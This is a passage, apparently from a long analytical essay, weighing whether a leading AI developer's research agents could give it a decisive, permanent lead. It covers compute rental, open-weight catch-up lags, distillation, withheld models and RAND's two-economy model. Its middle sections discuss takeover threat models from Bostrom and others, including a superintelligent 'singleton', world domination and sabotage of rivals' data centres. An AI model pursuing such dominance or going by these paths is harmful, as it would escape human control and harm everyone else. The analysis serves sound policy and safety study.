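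Anthropic and OpenAI also rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that these companies also compete with Anthropic. SpaceXAI, another rival, has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion worth of computing, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A developer that leads in research agents could therefore lose part of its computing because a rival wanted the chips back.

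For now, a leading developer with enough revenue can get more computing power by outbidding other users. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing power over the next few years. It argues that once they have taken most of it, they could keep scaling up only if AI transformed the economy. By then, the two companies would be competing more directly with each other for chips, and any chip the leader rented would be unavailable to its follower.

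## How quickly rivals catch up

Unlike a chip, a discovery can be used by any number of developers at the same time once they know about it. Premise 3 is that rivals cannot copy a leader's gains fast enough to stop its lead from growing. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly kept pace. On most measures, the best downloadable models trailed the best commercial ones by three to seven months, and the gap showed no clear upward trend. But these measurements cover only publicly released models, and in 2026 at least one leading developer kept its most capable agents to itself for months.

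### How gains spread

Published research is the most open way for rivals to learn about new methods. Within a year, the Muon optimizer spread this way from the NanoGPT speedrun to Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A follower can also learn from a result whose method stays secret, because the result shows what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months later. Developers of open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

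Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was released in April 2026 and scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 157.7 for the best model then available. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Meta was about two months behind. Meta also had about as many chips as some of the leaders, so hiring was probably not the only reason it got this close.

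Open-weight models spread gains more directly. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model, study it and train it further. Late in 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from followers, so publishing weights helps followers learn from one another more than it spreads the leader's newest methods.

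Rivals' access to model weights may also be narrowing. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that developers increasingly wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have become more commercial. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark private. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

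A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In early 2025 OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had done this with the outputs of OpenAI's models. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission. According to @IT, the White House raised the possibility of sanctions and of barring American companies from using Chinese models. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, and their accusations do not establish how much of any model's ability came from a rival.

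Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat earlier open-weight models but could not complete the hardest levels, and gives distillation as a possible explanation.

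The last way rivals can catch up is theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. Those secrets could help a rival build better infrastructure, but it would still have to train its own model. Stealing the leader's model weights would help a rival much more, because it could run the leader's research agents straight away.

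### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models are the followers whose lag has been measured most thoroughly. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they trailed the developers of closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months. It measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May by taking the best open-weight model available and counting back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

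"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had still not caught up by the strict rule, but the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the two models could count as level under the generous one.

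The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, the leaders would take about seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the strict figure than to the headline one. By the earlier calibration, an 8-point gap is equivalent to using about 3.4 times the training compute.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers of these models seem to tune them more closely to those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the gap could be overstated, because people who test open models often use outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

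The lag on cybersecurity has been similar or somewhat longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured it with two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

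AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it had tested from the first nine months of 2025. It had made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned against applying the result to other abilities, or assuming that open-weight models would soon match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found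 a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Open-weight models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind closed models for years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. The increase to four months and 8 points could easily be noise. The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a 3 December comparison that puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

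In June, Dborin (2026) had coincidentally forecast that the gap would close on that same date. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, he drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on one popular index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. He did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout.

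### Two rates behind one lag

A steady lag in months does not by itself show that followers are keeping up in capability. Two identical developers, one of which started later, would stay equally far apart in time even if neither copied anything, and the capability ratio between them could still be growing. The gap in index points is more informative, because equal steps on the index correspond to equal ratios of training compute. That gap has stayed at about 7 or 8 points, even though most developers of open-weight models have fewer chips than the leaders. Something has therefore been helping the followers about enough to offset the leaders' advantages.

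The size of the gap between two developers does not show how quickly the lead compounds (λ) or how quickly the follower copies (δ). In the equation for the gap, these rates matter only through their difference, so very different pairs of values produce the same steady gap. Suppose a leader's extra chips give it a fixed advantage of 0.5 a year, and the capability ratio holds steady at about 3.5. The lead might not compound at all while the follower copies slowly (λ = 0, δ = 0.4), or the lead might compound quickly while the follower copies even faster (λ = 1, δ = 1.4).

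A decade of steady lags would not reveal which of these cases the industry was in, because they look the same until something changes. If the leader halved the follower's rate of copying, the ratio in the first case would rise to 4.4 after a year and eventually settle at about 12. In the second case, it would reach 9.7 after a year and keep growing. The evidence so far therefore counts against premise 3 under today's conditions, in which leaders sell most of their best models and researchers change jobs freely. It gives much less reason to expect rivals to keep up if leaders become secretive.

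### How fast the cost of catching up falls

One way to estimate how quickly rivals can catch up is to measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published such an estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), using models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, MIRI identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line shows how fast the necessary compute fell.

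The compute needed fell by a factor of about two a year at one level and by a factor of 30,000 at another. The weighted average was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60-fold in the title, but the median was only 16-fold. After taking other research into account, MIRI expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match the leader's present level once the compute needed to reach that level has fallen tenfold. The table shows how long that would take at each of these rates, and the times differ greatly.

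| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to match the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |
| 200-fold | 5 months |

Most other estimates of progress in training methods are close to the second row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. But the estimates do not all measure the same thing. A leader has to find new methods, but a follower can also copy published ones, train on data generated by existing models, and skip approaches that have already failed. The higher estimate includes the gains from all of these, so it may be right for followers even if it is far too high for leaders.

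An earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), included almost the same calculation in an appendix. The median result was about tenfold a year, but results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and Ho and colleagues considered the method unreliable. They preferred a more elaborate method, which first estimates how much capability rises with compute when training methods stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that this estimate relies on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, fewer than the simple calculation uses. It also objects to leaving out distilled models, since followers do learn from existing models.

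The simple method has a serious weakness of its own. It selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so underestimating a single model's compute can distort the whole trend. An early version of the calculation gave 200-fold a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong. Recent models may also appear to use less compute than they do, because the data mostly leave out compute spent after the main training run and ignore the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the usual statistical assumptions could shift such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

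Some models have caught up quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was more capable than its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about an eleventh of the compute to train. That is equivalent to a reduction in compute of about 47-fold a year. Across companies, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch's index, nearly as high as GPT-5 at 150.0. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, an elevenfold saving would take more than two years. Both pairs are only examples, and neither shows how much of the saving came from copying.

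### Turnover at the top

The leading companies have also caught up with one another. Epoch AI tracked which of 168 models had the highest score on its index at any given time. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reads this as a sign of much fiercer competition and says the lead changed hands 17 times. The lead did pass between models that often, but companies often replaced their own model, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini and GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro. Many new leaders were also ahead by tiny margins. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 156.6 points, and two weeks later GPT-5.4 Pro passed it with 157.7, although the uncertainty on each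 score is several points. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would have lasted longer.

Even so, companies repeatedly overtook one another, and most leads were shorter than one model generation, which leaves little time for an advantage to compound. A small group could still be pulling ahead of everyone else while its members overtake one another. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to another Epoch AI comparison.

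### A forecast from 2023

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck also said that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reproduces the forecast from TechCrunch's report. *Thinking Through the AI Hype* (Newcomer, 2023) reported later that month that another journalist had the same deck, though the forecast itself comes from TechCrunch's account.

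The deck's wording is more careful than later summaries of it. It refers to companies in the plural, so changes in the lead among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not contradict it. The predicted failure to catch up comes in the cycles after 2025 and 2026, so a full test has to wait for the models of 2027 and beyond.

If the forecast were on course, however, companies outside the leading group should have been falling further behind by the end of 2026, and they were not. In April, the first model from Meta's new laboratory came within about two months of the leaders. In December, by Raschka's measure, an open-weight model from Moonshot was three months behind, and one from Amazon was six. These lags would have to grow severalfold to put the leaders out of reach. Anthropic also had a reason to make a bold forecast, since investors would pay more for a company that might soon be impossible to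 catch.

The most plausible defence of the forecast is that AI did too little of the research in 2025 and 2026 for leads to compound, and that the effect is only now starting. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025 is consistent with this. But it is also consistent with every major developer speeding up, and the public record does not show the leaders pulling away during that period.

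### Buying the leader's agents

Even if research agents did most of the research, a follower might use the leader's agents. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of how companies divide their spending between researchers and chips, has made this argument against the idea that recursive self-improvement would protect a lead. Suppose a leader uses its current model to build a better one, repeats the process, and then sells access to the result. A rival can buy access and use the leader's newest model to build the next generation, without having paid to develop the generations in between. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how the leader could prevent this, legally or technically.

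A company cannot gain an exclusive advantage from agents it sells to everyone, but its rivals do not automatically catch up. A rival can use an agent without learning how it was trained, so it still starts from its own older training methods and its own chips. It has to find or copy the missing improvements, although it now has much better agents to help. Selling the agents removes one cause of a compounding lead but leaves the leader's other advantages in place.

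The leader could simply refuse to sell to rivals. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Such bans rest mostly on contracts. According to @IT, developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. A ban can therefore bind a customer who has agreed to the terms, but it protects less against anyone else who obtains the outputs.

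A leader could also ration its agents. AI research may require so much computing that ordinary customers' limits would be far too low for it. OpenAI reported in a later update that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at customer prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A follower with 500 researchers would pay $1.2 million a day to match the median rate. A large company could afford that, but a cap on each customer's usage might still keep it from using that much. The leader would have its own reason to impose a cap, because serving a rival would leave fewer chips for its own researchers.

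Losing access to the best coding agents could hurt a developer. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep those agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40 percent of their team's staff. A follower that lost access to the leader's agents would probably lose less than that, because it could use its own agents or open-weight ones a few months older.

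### Models that rivals cannot use

The most effective reply to Whitfill is Davidson's point that a leader could keep its best agents private. It could still sell weaker models, or capable ones that do only a narrow range of tasks. Anthropic came close to doing this with Mythos in 2026.

Fortune (2026) revealed in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos with a small group of early users. A leaked draft announcement described the model as expensive to run, not ready for general release, and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". At the end of May, Fortune reported that only selected users could run Mythos, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic expected to offer models of this class to all customers within weeks. In the two months between these reports, most of Anthropic's rivals could not buy access. Anthropic's own research teams were already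 using Mythos in March, when they reported the fourfold uplift.

Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding the model were about safety and cost, and it did not say that it wanted to keep the model from competitors. Whatever the motive, nobody can distil a model they cannot query, and customers cannot use it to build a rival. If the company also keeps its methods secret, they can spread mainly through staff moves and theft. A developer that withholds its best agents therefore has to worry more about security.

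Release delays have been short so far. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay equals a little over two points on Epoch's index, or more than a quarter of the average gap to open-weight models. The delay would matter more if progress were faster inside the company than in public. METR's review of Anthropic also covers later unreleased models, so Mythos was not an isolated case.

Public rankings cannot show a lead that comes from unreleased models, because they date each ability from a model's release. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results and notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Its dataset lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives it no score.

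Withholding models can make a leader look easier to catch. Suppose a follower always reaches a given level eight months after the leader first reaches it internally. If the leader releases every model immediately, the measured lag is eight months. If it holds each model back for four months, the measured lag falls to four, though the follower is no faster. Followers can hold models back too, so the error depends on which side waits longer. To measure an internal lead, METR would need the same kind of data from Anthropic's rivals that it had from Anthropic.

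## Whether a lead can become decisive and permanent

Suppose a developer keeps its best agents private and its lead grows. Premise 4 is that this lead then becomes decisive, meaning that rivals can no longer contest it whatever they do, and that it lasts. A lead could be decisive for a few months without being permanent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. A company could leave its competitors permanently behind with a far smaller advantage, but Bostrom's reasoning about how one project could pull away from the rest applies to that case too.

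*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading group post, summarises that reasoning as a comparison between the usual gap separating a leading project from the next and the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's historical examples, the gap was between a few months and a few years. If the takeoff lasts one month and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes five months before the follower starts. If it lasts ten years, the two developers go through nearly all of it together. Because growth accelerates, a follower that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes can still be far weaker when the leader does finish. In the earlier example with E at 1.5, a six-month lead became a 27-fold ratio.

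Bostrom thought that a faster takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely. He also listed things that could narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, such as the spread of ideas, or governments that regulate the leader or take its gains. He distinguished having a decisive advantage from using it, and thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a group of people to use it to become a "singleton", a single decision-maker powerful enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

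### Objections from gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could jump so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he thought the question came down to whether single choices in the design of an AI system can have very large effects. Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years, and Grace quotes him as saying that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. He thought getting many details right mattered far more. On that view, no single insight would give a team a lead that others couldn't close.

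The transformer is an obvious counterexample, but it gave nobody a lasting lead, because its large savings in computing came only as models grew and Google's researchers had published the design in 2017. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out another weakness in Hanson's position. Hanson expected advanced AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. The essay describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as having taken over Hanson's side of the debate.

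Christiano's first objection, in a contribution to Grace's post, was that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. The group also usually gains more by selling or leasing its technology than by keeping it to itself. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Today's leaders are larger. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $33 billion a year, which would need to grow about 3,000-fold to match a world output of $100 trillion.

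One reader objected that a project might only have to overpower the main armies, or steal wealth faster than other people create it, rather than outproduce the whole world. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

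*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the world. In the first case, economic growth might jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent. Christiano expected the second, in which weaker AI systems transform the world before anyone builds the most powerful ones. The leader's rivals would then already have strong AI of their own when the most powerful systems arrived. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise think a slow takeoff is more likely to leave several powers in contention, because competitors would have time to catch up and a commercial developer would probably license copies of its system.

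### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, accepted Christiano's picture of gradual AI progress for the sake of argument and claimed that such progress could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. He put the chance at 30 percent or more.

He started from the Industrial Revolution. He reckoned that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years might be worth as much as a 30-year lead would have been then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A company could protect its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone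 else's, and making research ten times as effective would not do the same for spying.

Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. A time lead shrinks when everyone's research speeds up, as in the earlier example of two developers that buy the same agents. Kokotajlo compared the leader to a car that gets a tenth of its acceleration from its engine and the rest from a wind that pushes every car equally. The car's lead grows slightly in distance but becomes much shorter in time.

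The correction matters most when developers share most of their progress, and less if the leader's private agents do most of the leader's research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader asked whether gaining that advantage depends on the company's lead in time or on how many ideas its rivals lack, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might be the ideas. If so, a leader could become more dangerous to its rivals even while its lead in months was shrinking.

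### What the leader would have to do

A follower on the same growth path will still reach the leader's current level later, however large the ratio between their capabilities becomes. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use the time before then to stop the follower from getting there.

The United States had such an interval between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One participant in Grace's reading group thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and ended the four-year American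 monopoly by testing its own bomb in 1949.

An AI developer with a six-month lead has fewer ways than a state to make its lead permanent. It could buy up the supply of new chips, but its rivals would keep their existing ones. It could take its rivals' customers, but investors might keep funding a follower that was about to catch up. It could sabotage its rivals' data centres, but that would be a crime and might lead both its own government and theirs to intervene.

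The leader could also try to turn its lead in software into a lead in factories, power stations and chips, which rivals cannot copy from a published paper. But physical production is slow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, cites estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. At those speeds, a six-month lead would end before the leader could finish a data centre started on the first day. Better AI might shorten these times, but not evenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that research will speed up most where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive.

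Governments could also intervene before a lead became permanent. Bostrom expected that a state that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor or take control of the developers. He thought this would be easier with a very large project than with a small one kept secret from the start, and today's leading developers are very large. But he warned that the authorities might not notice an intelligence explosion coming. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The essay therefore recommends acting in advance, for instance by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

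If a government took over the leading developer, the lead might become permanent, but it would belong to the state. A rival company would then have lost to a government, which is not the outcome premise 4 describes.

### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma's report is the most detailed attempt to work out when a temporary lead in AI turns into lasting dominance. It replaces Bostrom's term with "decisive economic advantage", a situation in which feedback keeps widening the gap between two economies and, barring a large outside shock, the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The term concerns economic size and does not require the leader to be able to conquer anyone.

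In the model, a leading and a following economy each produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI that can do any human job. The model tracks the gaps between them, each as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. The gap in the quality of AI technology is q, the gap in how widely the economy uses AI is u, the gap in hardware is h, and the gap in income is y. With new letters in place of Sytsma's, some of which already have other meanings here, the equations after the initial head start are:

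- dq/dt = s·q + b·min(u, h)
- du/dt = c·q − d·u − p·max(u − h, 0)
- dh/dt = m·y − f·h

The first term, s·q, is the effect of a technology gap on its own growth, and s corresponds to λ − δ in the earlier equation for the gap between two developers. If s is negative, copying outweighs compounding and the gap tends to close. The number b measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and it multiplies the smaller of u and h because an economy learns only from systems it has the hardware to run. In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use (c), the gap in use shrinks as the follower adopts AI too (d), and a shortage of hardware limits use (p). In the third, a richer economy builds more hardware (m), while the follower's building closes the gap (f).

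If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, y equals q + u. An economy with technology twice as good and three times as much effective labour from AI would have six times the income.

Sytsma finds that, within the ranges used in the paper, small gaps grow whenever s is positive, whatever the values of the other numbers. If s is negative, the gaps can still grow through what Sytsma calls a flywheel, in which wider use improves the technology, which in turn widens use. With plentiful hardware, this happens if b·c is larger than |s|·d. For example, if s is −0.2 and d is 0.2, it is enough for b and c to each exceed 0.2.

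When hardware is scarce, the flywheel stalls, but income can replace it by paying for more hardware. The gaps then grow if b·m exceeds |s|·(f − m). With s at −0.2, f at 0.2 and m at 0.05, b would have to exceed 0.6. Slow investment delays the growth of an income gap, but it cannot stop a gap that the technology is driving when hardware is plentiful.

### What the simulations found

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every uncertain number at random from a wide range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

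| Head start | Runs in which the gaps close | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 to 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20 to 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20 to 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20 to 22% | 62% | 58% |

If two economies started out equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years to become a hundred times larger. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would equal ten years of the follower's total output.

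A longer head start made the gap larger by the end of a run, but whether gaps grew or closed depended on the feedback and hardly at all on the head start.

The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the row and the speed of investment, also counted as decisive economic advantages because their gaps were growing. Yet after 20 years the leader's income in these runs was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, so the follower might reasonably think it was still competitive. The label is therefore a poor guide to how soon a follower would notice the growing gap.

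Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive s. They took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In another 80, the main driver was income reinvested in hardware. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because a hardware shortage soon limited wider use of AI.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy package, "full-stack denial", resembles strict export controls and slows both the leader's technology and its hardware expansion. Where s was positive, the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of cases and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. Where s was negative, it prevented the gap in 93 percent of cases. A milder package, meant to limit how widely the leader's AI spread to other markets, prevented the gap in less than 1 percent of cases with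 a positive s. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of those cases.

### How much depends on one range

The apparently strong support these results give premise 4 depends heavily on the range for s. Sytsma drew s evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. In those runs, a technology gap widened itself by assumption, and the simulation could show only how much it widened in 20 years.

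About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive s, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is between 5 and 6 percent. If the range for s had ended at 0.1 instead of 0.5, only a quarter of draws would have been positive, and the share of all runs reaching a hundredfold gap would probably have been below 25 percent instead of 51 percent.

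The upper end of the range is a very strong assumption. With s at 0.5, the logarithm of the technology ratio doubles every 17 months. If a leader's technology started out 1.65 times as good as its follower's, it would be about 440 times as good after five years, even without the other loops.

Sytsma derived this figure from Forethought's work on automated research. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automation made progress four times as fast and only the leader had it, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. That leaves 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. But premise 3 is about how much of an advantage survives copying. If a tenth survived, the upper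 end would be 0.21, and if half did, it would be 1.05.

The derivation also seems to mix up two kinds of advantage. An extra 0.53 a year is a difference in speed, which would be a fixed advantage (Δ) in the earlier equation for the gap. But s multiplies the gap, so the leader's advantage in speed grows as the gap does. With a fixed advantage of 0.5 a year and copying at 15 percent a year, which Sytsma takes as the central estimate, the lead would become huge but level off at a technology ratio of about 28 if the other loops were too weak to matter.

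Sytsma also kept s constant for 20 years, but the evidence on growth spurts suggests that strong feedback may fade. If s were 0.5 for two years and −0.15 afterwards, then without the other loops, a ratio of 1.65 would rise to 3.9 and fall to about 1.1 by year 20. In a footnote, Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit.

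The finding that interventions fail has a similar weakness. The strongest denial package lowers s by only 0.06, so it cannot make s negative unless s was already close to zero. A policy that slowed the leader's own research more than that, or helped the follower copy faster, might do much better. The simulations show that weak measures do not stop strong feedback, but they are much weaker evidence that no measure would.

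The percentages are not probabilities. Drawing s evenly from a range covers the possibilities, but it would give a forecast only if every value in the range were equally likely. Sytsma says the report does not forecast, and assumes throughout that developers can keep such AI under control. The report's opening pages describe falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold, but Sytsma concludes that such an advantage need not be permanent, because the underlying conditions can change.

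In the model, a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, and the sign of s matters more than the length of the head start. Developers of closed models mostly have more chips than developers of open-weight models, but the gap between their models has stayed steady, which suggests that s is at or below zero under current conditions. Nobody has measured s for developers that keep their best agents private.

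### From economies to companies

The two sides in Sytsma's model are blocs of countries, but they could also be single countries. Companies also have these feedback loops. Besides the loop through revenue and chips, a developer with more users can learn more from how they use its models. But the numbers would be different for companies, and several of the differences favour the follower.

Copying is probably easier between companies than between hostile blocs. Researchers can leave one San Francisco laboratory for another, while blocs can restrict travel and trade. Hardware gaps may also close faster between companies. Sytsma's hardware figures reflect how long it takes to build chip plants and data centres, but a company can rent existing computing. A follower in Sytsma's model also has to pay for hardware out of its smaller income, whereas investors can fund a developer that has fallen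 behind.

A leading company has one advantage over a leading country, because its rivals can go bankrupt and disappear in a way countries cannot. A follower might therefore drop out long before the leader was a hundred times as large. But a company cannot impose export controls on a competitor or defend itself against its own government.

When a company sells AI, its customers keep part of the gain, so an economy could become far richer than its rivals without any one of its developers dominating the rest. The United States, for example, has stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index while its companies have overtaken one another. A follower among them would share many of the leader's advantages, including the country's investors, researchers and supply of chips.

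## What a developer with good-enough research agents loses

A developer that settles for good-enough research agents might end up a few weeks behind its rivals, or it might fall further behind every year. The outcome depends on what the developer limits, for how long, and whether its rivals do the same. It loses the most if it permanently caps what the agents can do.

### A permanent cap

Suppose a developer decides never to use agents more capable than today's in its research. It can still build and sell better models, but only people and today's agents work on them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate E by adding the contributions of two loops, and this cap breaks the one that runs through AI. In the earlier example each loop contributed 0.4, so the cap would lower E from 0.8 to 0.4.

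Compare this developer with a rival that has the same staff and chips but keeps improving its agents. Both start with an A of 1 and a growth rate of 1.1 a year, and neither copies the other. With t in years:

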